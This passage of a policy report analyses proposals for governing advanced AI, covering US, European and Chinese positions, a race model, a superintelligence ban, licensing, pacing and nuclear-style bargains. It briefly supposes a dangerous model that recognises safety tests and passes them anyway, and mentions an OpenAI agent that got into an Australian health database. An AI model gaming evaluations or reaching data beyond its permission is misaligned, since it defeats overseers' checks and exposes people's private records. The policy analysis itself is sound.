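The Trump administration has mostly claimed leadership by promising to stay ahead. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He described American AI as the gold standard and offered other countries a partnership, as long as they did not regulate American companies too tightly. He also said that concerns about safety would not simply be abandoned.

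*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens by describing a race for "global dominance" and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The administration planned to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, tighten controls on chips for adversaries, and oppose Chinese influence in international bodies. It also wanted research on how to understand and control AI systems, and tests of the strongest models for threats such as biological weapons. American agencies would do this work, so in the plan these dangers are a reason to strengthen the American government rather than international governance.

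The United States also convenes other states when it favours the subject. It held the G20 presidency in 2026, and in September the group adopted *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) at Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The text opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress, and promises to "revitalize our factory floors". All the members, including China and Russia, backed the framework, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said at the event that every company has to take it upon itself to develop AI safely.

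Britain will inherit a G20 that has already agreed on a text about AI, but that text is about growth. Burnham can fairly say that the group can reach consensus, though it has not yet shown that it can do so on anything that requires sacrifices from its members.

### Europe and the example of regulation

The European Union made the clearest attempt to lead through regulation. In her annual speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that AI would improve health care and raise productivity. She then quoted the sentence on extinction that Sunak would use six weeks later. She concluded that Europe and its partners should lead the way to a new global framework, and called the EU's planned AI Act a blueprint for the whole world. Sunak started from the same premises but thought it was too early for laws.

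European leaders also wanted the law to help their companies compete. When negotiators agreed on the act that December, Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, called it a "launchpad" for European companies to lead the global AI race. The idea is that customers will prefer AI they can trust, and that foreign companies will adopt Europe's standards everywhere to avoid building separate products.

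An example persuades other governments only while the one setting it seems happy with the results. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) reports that the EU withdrew a planned AI liability directive and considered postponing parts of the AI Act. The paper presents this as part of a wider turn in 2025 from shared safety work to innovation and national competition. The EU has since postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. These changes give governments that doubted the European model in 2023 more reason to doubt it.

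France wants to host international talks on AI and also compete in the field, much as Britain did under Sunak. Its delegate reminded the Security Council in 2025 that France had launched the Global Partnership on AI with Canada, according to the United Nations record of the debate. At his Paris summit earlier that year, President Emmanuel Macron received participants from more than a hundred countries and announced 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI.

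### China, India and the states left out

China often claims to speak for countries that others exclude. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a forum for countries in China's overseas infrastructure program. In the initiative, China asks that AI always remain under human control, declares that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups and "technological monopolies" that hold other countries back. Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice minister, repeated the point about equal rights at Bletchley, to a British audience that was more interested in catastrophic risk.

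China later proposed an institution to go with these principles. At the 2025 APEC summit in South Korea, Xi said that a World AI Cooperation Organization could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that the organization might be based in Shanghai, and that Trump had flown home before the leaders met, so Xi did not have to compete with him for attention. Xi returned to the theme in Shanghai in July 2026, calling for shared rules and technical standards. Fu Cong's complaint to the Security Council about exclusive technology clubs comes from the same initiative.

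In this argument, the main harm is exclusion. Loss of control is mentioned, but a poor country that can't afford good AI is already harmed, even without an accident. This appeals to many governments that have no AI companies and little fear of superintelligence. But China is also one of the two strongest AI powers and a large exporter of cheap models. Its interests match those of poorer countries on access and on American export controls. They may not match on whether a developer should pay for damage its model causes abroad, or on how much an importing country may inspect. The organization is meant to prevent a monopoly, but its headquarters would be in China, which would give China considerable influence.

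India also claims to represent poorer countries and competes with China for that role. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit, he said that AI governance must also ensure access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are most lacking. India then hosted the next summit. India's claim is easier to believe than China's in one respect, because India is still far behind the United States and China in AI, but neither India nor China has asked poorer countries to choose a representative.

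### "We must lead so that AI is safe"

All these claims depend on some reason why one country's leadership is good for the rest. Two AI executives published the most developed reasoning of this kind in 2024.

In a July Washington Post article on who will control the future of AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that either the United States and its allies would build an AI that spreads its benefits widely, or authoritarian states would use AI to entrench their power. "There is no third option", he wrote. He asked for better security at AI companies, more data centers and power plants, clearer export rules, and new international institutions. He also wanted continuing dialogue with China, but under a coalition led by the United States.

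Dario Amodei of Anthropic went into more detail in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October. Most of the essay is about AI's benefits, such as fitting fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. In a section on peace and government, he proposed an "entente" of democracies. They would secure their supply of chips, develop AI quickly and delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would then use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to every country that supported the coalition. Eventually even the adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing.

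Both texts rest on a stronger argument than a wish to win. Powerful AI is coming, and one country's restraint will not prevent it. Whoever has it first may gain a military advantage large enough to dictate terms. A developer needs a comfortable lead over its rivals to have time to be careful. Democracies have courts, a free press and elections that make it harder for rulers to abuse such power. If these premises are true, a democratic lead makes both an accident and a tyranny less likely.

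The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman partly supports this. Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. A rival can overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to the rival, and losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is its enmity towards the leader. The rival therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e.

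At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 lets the leader choose a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.6 lowers the chance to 40 percent. So a larger lead makes the world safer, as Altman and Amodei assume, but so does less enmity. If enmity falls by half, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4. A coalition that blocks its rival's chips and seeks military superiority probably increases both the lead and the enmity. If it doubles the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but enmity also doubles from 0.5 to 1, the safety level stays at 0.4.

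### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

The leader in the model uses its whole lead to improve safety, because it knows how great the danger is and gains nothing from winning by a larger margin. A real government may think the danger is small, or may prefer to keep more of its lead even if that is less safe.

Arab News reported that Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "we're leading now over China by a lot" and that he would encourage AI, "not rein it in". If he is right about the lead, the condition that Altman and Amodei wanted has been met, but the government sees the lead as something to protect rather than a reason to slow down.

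Amodei, by contrast, does want to use the lead to slow down. He has repeatedly called for slower development since September 2026, and he still asks for stricter controls on chip exports to China. These positions are consistent, because export controls widen the lead and a slowdown uses it up. But the argument depends on who makes the decision, because a company can't use its country's whole lead by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States is nine months ahead of China but the best American company is only one month ahead of the next. Without a rule for all American developers, that company can slow down for only one month before its American rival catches up. To use the other eight months for safety, the government would have to impose such a rule.

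The premise that democracies are safer leaders also has to hold for the institutions that would make the decisions. Elections and courts can restrain a president, but they work slowly and don't give foreigners a vote. Altman himself told the Security Council in 2026 that laboratories in San Francisco can't make the most important decisions alone.

### Whether the lead can last

A country that leads China in AI uses up its lead when it slows down to work on safety. If it is twelve months ahead and stops advancing completely, it can do twelve months of safety work before China catches up. If it puts half of its effort into safety and so advances at half speed, China needs 24 months to catch up, but the leader still does only twelve months' worth of safety work. After that, it must either race or make an agreement with China. On these assumptions, a lead postpones the need for coordination but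 does not remove it.

Amodei answered in 2024 that even a temporary advantage might be turned into a lasting one. That would solve the problem if it worked, but it is also what China would fear most. Katzke and Futerman's argument that a race could provoke a war applies to a coalition as much as to a single state.

The lead also depends on allies. The National reports that a new measure to limit China's access to chips, which Amodei supports, has met opposition in the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Netherlands is a democracy, yet it would bear much of the cost of a lead that belongs mainly to American companies. Restrictions also give China a stronger motive to develop its own supply. Dawn links Beijing's support for the cheaper models of the Chinese company DeepSeek to its pursuit of what it calls "algorithmic sovereignty".

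The lead may not disappear soon, because chip factories take years to build, and a few years might be enough if the safety research went well. But the argument holds only if the lead is large, lasts long enough and does not provoke the other side too much. Export controls that enlarge and prolong the lead may also provoke the other side more.

### Whether others would accept the result

Amodei's plan ends with the rest of the world accepting a bargain, but the Chinese reaction so far suggests that this would be hard to achieve. A few weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster called the leading American models "distorted". It accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over the technology, and singled out Anthropic.

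The accusation is partly unfair, since a limit that stops a model from helping with biological weapons protects Chinese people too. But it has some basis, because Amodei wrote that the coalition should hold back its adversaries and gain military superiority over them. A Chinese official who has read this has some reason to suspect that the next safety proposal from Amodei's company serves the same aim. The leadership argument can therefore make it harder for its advocates to win trust for an agreement with China.

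The democracies may not accept the result either. Burnham wants full access to new American models and independent checks on their developers, which implies that he does not simply trust the leader to ensure safety. A coalition of democracies also needs its strongest member to accept common rules. In 2026 the American government rejected global rules, while China's authoritarian government asked for them. China may not be sincere, but the two worlds Altman presented as the choice in 2024 did not include this situation. His speech to the Security Council, in which he urged rival countries to come together, was much closer to a third option.

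### Why Trump rejects global rules

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump acknowledged both the danger and the benefit of AI. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people must manage very carefully, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine quotes a longer passage, in which he said that AI offers prosperity to people all over the world, so he did not want to do anything that could destroy its potential. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow it.

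His reasoning also depends on the premises that the United States can manage the bad elements at home and that global rules would hold it back in its race with China. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) notes that he has often warned about the second. He accepts the premises about benefits and rivalry in the full argument for coordination, and mainly rejects the claim that no state can deal with the danger alone.

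Trump relies mainly on a voluntary agreement to govern AI at home. On September 29, 2026, he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026) also reports that his government prefers industry self-regulation. Audits could make a real difference if the auditors were free to publish their findings and the companies acted on them, but the accord doesn't let the government stop a company that ignores them.

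The accord's larger gap is that it gives people outside the United States no role. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health database came from an American company under American supervision. Australia had no say in that company's controls and would have none under the accord. Sunak's remark about borders applies here. Even if American self-regulation worked well enough for Americans, other governments would have reason to want rules, or at least a right to be told.

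Trump's worry about China is better founded, but its strength depends on the rule. A fixed ceiling on AI capabilities would erase the US lead, since China could keep working until it reached the same ceiling. A rule that slowed both countries equally would preserve that lead if China complied, which would have to be verified. A duty to report serious incidents would hardly slow anyone.

In practice, Trump seems to draw a similar line: he is willing to coordinate with other states as long as none of them can tell an American company to stop. On the day of his speech in Shenzhen, Xi asked him to coordinate on security risks and on keeping AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though it did not describe any specific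 mechanism. His government had already agreed to set up a channel with Beijing for AI incidents, and had led the G20 to its compact on growth.

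## Proposals to ban, limit or slow advanced AI

Trump won't let other countries stop an American AI company, but many campaigners, and some of the people who run such companies, want somebody to have that power. Few of them deny that AI could bring great benefits, so they have to explain what would happen to those benefits under their proposals. People who want to prohibit superintelligence expect narrower AI to provide most of the medical cures and economic growth. Under a licensing system, a developer may go ahead once it has shown that its model is safe. Supporters of a slowdown expect the same benefits to arrive later.

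| | Prohibition | Licensing and inspection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Building superintelligence | Building or releasing a powerful model without approval | How fast developers improve the strongest models |
| Who checks | States, by tracking chips and data centers | A regulator, with independent testers | Outside evaluators who work inside the companies |
| What follows a breach | Sanctions and export controls; prison in one American bill | No license, an order to shut down, or exclusion from the market | Bad publicity for now; penalties if governments make it a legal duty |
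| What it assumes about the danger | Nobody will know in time how to control superintelligence | Testers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one | Researchers can greatly reduce the danger if they have more time |

### A treaty against superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called for an international ban on superintelligence in an essay in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the United States to prohibit it at home and then form a group of countries that do the same. If anyone outside the group tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

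Miotti thinks better safety rules would not be enough, because nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, and research on the problem is falling further behind. Even if one laboratory found a method, another could go ahead without it.

Supporters of a ban disagree about how long it should last. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed the letter, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that it would ban superintelligence permanently, force companies that violate the ban to shut down, and send individual developers to prison for 20 years. Unlike the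 letter, the bill would give up whatever benefits only superintelligence can provide, even if safety research succeeds.

In *Taking control*, a paper written for the 2023 Bletchley summit that now bears a later date, Miotti argued that the danger comes from a few companies building ever larger general models, and that most useful AI, such as programs that detect cancer, doesn't need this scale. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, because the benefits that Altman and Amodei described to the Security Council, a mathematical proof and a possible way to edit genes, came from companies that build large general models. A ban that stopped such models would mean giving up large benefits, while little would be lost for now if the ban spared them.

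Miotti defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly more capable than humans, fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security forces. Inspectors can't check for these traits until a developer has trained the model, so they need something they can measure beforehand. In 2023 Miotti proposed capping the computing power used in training at 10²⁴ operations, roughly the scale of ChatGPT at the time. Developers have since passed that level, so the same cap today would take away models that millions of people use.

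A cap is fairly easy to verify, since satellites can detect the data centers and one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. But Miotti concedes that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If, hypothetically, the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the authorities would have to lower a cap of 10²⁴ to about 8 × 10²¹ after seven years to keep that ability out of reach. The rule would then cover many more computers, and Miotti's promise that it leaves most AI alone would be harder to keep.

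Critics also say that a ban gives the lead to whoever breaks it. If Miotti is right that nobody can control superintelligence, a violator gains no lead, because it can't control the system either. The objection therefore depends on Miotti being wrong about control, or on the violator believing he is. A government that believes he is wrong might break the treaty expecting to keep control, and if he is right, a single violation could be fatal.

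He replies that people were also pessimistic about limiting nuclear weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. This comparison helps him less than it seems to, because the danger of superintelligence lies in building it. The relevant record is therefore how many countries have built nuclear weapons, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested them since the nonproliferation treaty opened for signature in 1968. A superintelligence treaty that worked equally well would probably delay the technology rather than prevent it.

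### Licensing and inspection

*Taking control* also proposed a second, lower threshold. A company would need no permission to train a model below it. To train a model between the two thresholds, a company would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Only a multinational consortium could do research above the upper threshold, and it would have to share the benefits around the world. Regulators would also have a "kill switch", the power to order a developer or the owner of its computers to stop training or withdraw a model. Miotti wanted governments to hold drills, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

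Miotti wrote that the voluntary policies of AI companies let a developer continue until testers find that a model is dangerous. He wanted the developer to prove first that the model is safe, as the builder of a nuclear reactor must. But he admitted that AI experts don't know how to prove this. If regulators applied the rule literally, they would have to refuse every application, so licensing would amount to a ban until the science improved. They could accept ordinary tests instead and let useful models through, but a dangerous model that recognized the tests might also pass.

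Most of the recent proposals accept that risk and call for better tests. In September 2026, Finland, Norway and at least twenty other countries proposed common safety protocols, compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for the most powerful AI. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticizes the Security Council for not considering the plan.

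The Future of Life Institute did not think the speeches at the UN that week went far enough. Its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), in a *Statement* on September 24, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but asked every country to do four things at once:

- license AI systems both before development and before release;
- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable if the harm is significant;
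- halt the most dangerous research, above all on AI that improves itself;
- shut companies that can't meet basic safety requirements out of the market.

Aguirre believes that "controllable AI tools" could still cure diseases and drive scientific discovery. His plan doesn't need a treaty, since any country can close its own market. Closing a market as large as the European Union's could put significant pressure on a developer. A small country acting alone would mostly lose access to good models while the danger abroad remained, so it has a reason to act with others.

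*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes international inspection within a system centered on the United Nations. It takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model because the agency combines strict inspections with technical help. The paper also criticizes export controls and "technological blockades", as Chinese diplomats do. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who doubts that China is racing towards superintelligence, led the World Internet Conference program that produced the paper. Researchers at Beijing institutions wrote most of it, and staff of Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies contributed.

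An important weakness of the atomic agency as a model is that the five recognized nuclear powers do not have to accept the full inspections required of countries without nuclear weapons. The most advanced AI developers are in the United States and China, so a system that exempted the strongest states would miss most of the danger.

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, also appeal to precedent. They point out in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. But the two examples support different policies. The international rules on disease mainly require states to prepare for and report outbreaks, which is closer to the incident reporting that Altman and Amodei want than to a license.

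### Who would hold the power to stop a model

In June 2026 the United States showed how fast a government can stop a model. On June 12 it barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to disable both. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. The restriction was also based on users' nationality, which does not show whether a model is safe. Fortune (2026) reports that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it had similar abilities.

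Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects to giving officials this kind of power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as arguing that people who worry about whether AI will do what we want forget to ask the same about regulators. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules, since only they can afford enough lawyers.

His first point is a good reason to limit a regulator's discretion, for instance through published criteria, court appeals and a deadline for each decision. It is less convincing as a reason to have no regulator, because without one the same power stays with a few executives. The objection is strongest against Miotti's consortium, which would be the only lawful developer of the most powerful AI. It would have no rival to expose its mistakes, and whoever controlled it might dominate everyone else.

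### The letter "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories worried that AI would soon do much of the research to build its successors while competition kept every company from slowing down.

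In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked only that the United States back joint work by several countries on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. They also did not say what the tools were or who would decide to use them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, supported the request and read it as preparation for later coordination rather than a call to slow down now.

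The letter also includes the condition claim. Reece (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that society may need "the option to buy time" to realize AI's potential. An option places little burden on companies until someone uses it, which probably made it easier for people from competing companies to sign.

The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reverses the order. It calls for a slowdown first, to gain time to build checks against secret development, independent tests of dangerous abilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. Rivals won't slow down much until they can check on one another, but if they first spend years building the checks, the slowdown may come too late. A compromise would be to start with short delays that a company can withstand even if its rivals cheat.

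### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei (2026) went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that he had come to believe companies must improve their models more slowly, though without halting progress. He cited the July attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then does the same. He begins the piece with the cures and growth he expects from AI, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

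His plan has three steps, and each asks something of governments:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this by itself, and governments should require the other leading developers to match it.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments should support the forms of coordination that are legally difficult.
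3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn a lot from studying current models. He wrote that America would not lose its lead in a coordinated slowdown. Freedom Bunker reports that he estimates American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If America alone slowed down for two years, it would lose that lead, so his claim holds only if China also slows down or export controls hold it back for long enough.

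A delay could also mean the deaths of people whom AI would have saved. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 62 million a year. If the delayed AI would have prevented a tenth of these, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. With a world population of roughly 8.2 billion, that is the same expected loss as a 0.08 percent chance that everyone dies. If the aim is to save as many living people as possible, the delay is justified if a well-used year would reduce the risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. Governments could make up some of the lost time in other ways. In June, Amodei suggested that regulators approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

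Altman agreed with the September essay and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public. Holding them back would reduce misuse but do little about the danger Amodei stresses most, since a model can help build its successor without being released.

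Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

The second step drew the most criticism abroad. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that an AI-designed disease would also affect countries outside the coalition. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), saw the step as an attempt to protect an American monopoly and exclude China from governing AI. The second step may therefore make the third one harder.

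### A speed limit on self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first reason counts only against a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable.

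Amodei now asks Congress for a law with five parts: risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. The speed limit is the most specific part. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company could not use it for research on future models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already waits 14 days before doing so, except for safety research.

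An example calculated for this report shows why the length of the wait matters. Suppose the first model takes 180 days to build, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The building times are then 180, 90, 45 days and so on, which never add up to more than 360, so in theory any number of generations could fit into a year. If developers have to wait 90 days before starting each new model, the second is ready after 360 days and the third after 495, and they can never produce more than about four a year. With a 14-day wait, the limit is about 26.

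In practice, older models could continue the research during the wait, so the effect would be smaller. The rule also limits how often the models improve but not how much they improve each time. It would be harder to verify than a cap on computing power, because satellite images can't show which model is doing research inside a data center. An international version would need inspectors inside Chinese companies as well as American ones.

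### What had followed by December 2026

The companies had taken some of these steps themselves. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had been working inside Anthropic since mid-October. Mowshowitz writes that such evaluators don't get quite the same access as employees, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic had also postponed the main training of its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks, or about a ninth of the shorter delay Amodei had called for.

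In the meantime, Google released four new models between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic released two in November, as the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported, before putting further general releases on hold.

Governments had done much less. The White House accord encourages companies to admit independent evaluators but doesn't require them to. The incident hotline between Washington and Beijing is a small part of Amodei's third step and the closest thing to what the July letter requested. But a hotline can't measure or limit the pace of development, and no government had publicly committed to building tools that could.

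Congress had several bills to consider. One, from two Republican senators and a Democrat, would make developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models. Another would require independent evaluations and incident reports. Common Dreams reported in September that the House had left to campaign before acting on them. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a law, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

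## Proposals to trade a share of the benefits for restraint

Bans, licenses and slowdowns all require states to give something up. Some people propose offering states a share of AI's benefits in return. This is the exchange claim, and most people who make it use nuclear energy as their model.

### The nuclear bargain

On December 8, 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international body, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes this "Atoms for Peace" speech as an attempt to use America's lead in the most important new technology of its time to promote good uses and reduce the danger.

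Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 instead of a uranium bank. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes, so it inspects reactors as well as promoting them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the states that have it promise to help. The recognized nuclear powers also promise to negotiate disarmament. Members may not supply states outside the agency's safeguards with nuclear material or the equipment to process it, so a state that refuses inspections loses its suppliers.

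President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. It is hard to say how much of this restraint was due to the offer of reactors. West Germany and Japan, for example, also had American promises to defend them, which gave them less need for a bomb.

There were failures too. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in that reactor. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation, but it could not take back the plutonium or the skills. Pakistan's program relied on centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan copied while working for a Dutch company in the civilian enrichment industry.

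In 1994 North Korea explicitly agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for two power reactors and deliveries of fuel oil. The reactors were years behind schedule in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the deal collapsed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Each side could claim that the other had not kept its commitments.

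Political scientists disagree about whether civilian nuclear help makes the spread of weapons more likely overall. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller replied in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programs have not been significantly more likely to seek the bomb. He thinks such programs make weapons easier to build but also make secret work easier to detect and sanctions more painful. The exchange works only if the fear of losing the help discourages a state from seeking weapons more than its new abilities encourage it.

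### An agency and a chip agreement

The fullest attempt to copy this system for AI is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield. The paper, funded by the Future of Life Institute, proposes four institutions. The basis is national regulation, which would require companies to assess the risks of their largest training runs in advance and might eventually require permission for them. An International AI Agency would harmonize the national rules, check that states and companies follow them, and help its members with skills, computing power and joint projects for the public good.

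The incentive to join would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, under which the countries that produce the most advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to states that meet the agency's standards. States could not simply stockpile chips and then leave, because the chips become outdated within a few years or even months. Manufacturers might also add a component that slows or stops the chip unless its electronic approval is regularly renewed.

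In one respect this would be easier to enforce than the nuclear rules. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the items that nuclear suppliers control, whereas many steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could therefore run the agreement by themselves. But Belfield admits that his proposals, like other plans based on computing power, would be much less attractive if the strongest AI stopped needing enormous numbers of chips in one place.

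The offer also differs from the nuclear one because the United States already restricts chip sales, so for many countries the reward would be an exemption from those restrictions. Belfield expects complaints, like those about the nuclear treaty, that some states are allowed to have a dangerous technology and others are not. He also thinks the agency would probably start without China, because the United States fears espionage and China objects to the chip controls. China could in principle get chips later by proving that it complies, but until then it would have neither the benefits nor the duties.

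### Chips for Peace and other ways to share

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI gives sharing a larger role. In his plan, the United States and its democratic allies would make three connected commitments. They would regulate the development of advanced AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use measures such as chip export controls to prevent outsiders from undermining either commitment. *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024) discusses whether such a plan is feasible when Congress is deadlocked and world politics is turbulent.

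The plan resembles Amodei's coalition of democracies, but O'Keefe wants members to regulate dangerous AI, while Amodei wanted to reward countries for supporting the coalition. A government could support the coalition without having any safety rules, so rewarding support may not lead to restraint.

Not all benefit sharing involves an exchange. Before the Paris summit, its chief organizer, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, both of which would have been gifts. Belfield mentions a moral argument for such gifts, that everyone should share in the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of the risk. He contrasts such gifts with deals like the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries let others use their plants and other genetic resources in return for part of the proceeds. Poorer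 countries might similarly offer data for training AI, or promise to prevent misuse on their territory that could harm richer countries. Belfield leaves open how much bargaining power this would give them.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to give partner countries access to useful AI applications, partly so that they would want less computing power of their own for frontier models. It also recommended that data centers in the Gulf come with safeguards to keep the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States. This restraint would protect America's lead, but it would reduce the danger only if America used that lead carefully.

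Offers of this kind attract governments. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). The two states are unfriendly, so the fact that both joined suggests they value access to AI highly, though joining a framework is a much smaller step than giving up a technology.

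### A joint laboratory

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a shared AI project. European governments founded it in the 1950s because accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. The largest AI models pose the same cost problem. A joint laboratory might also end the AI race by replacing the competitors.

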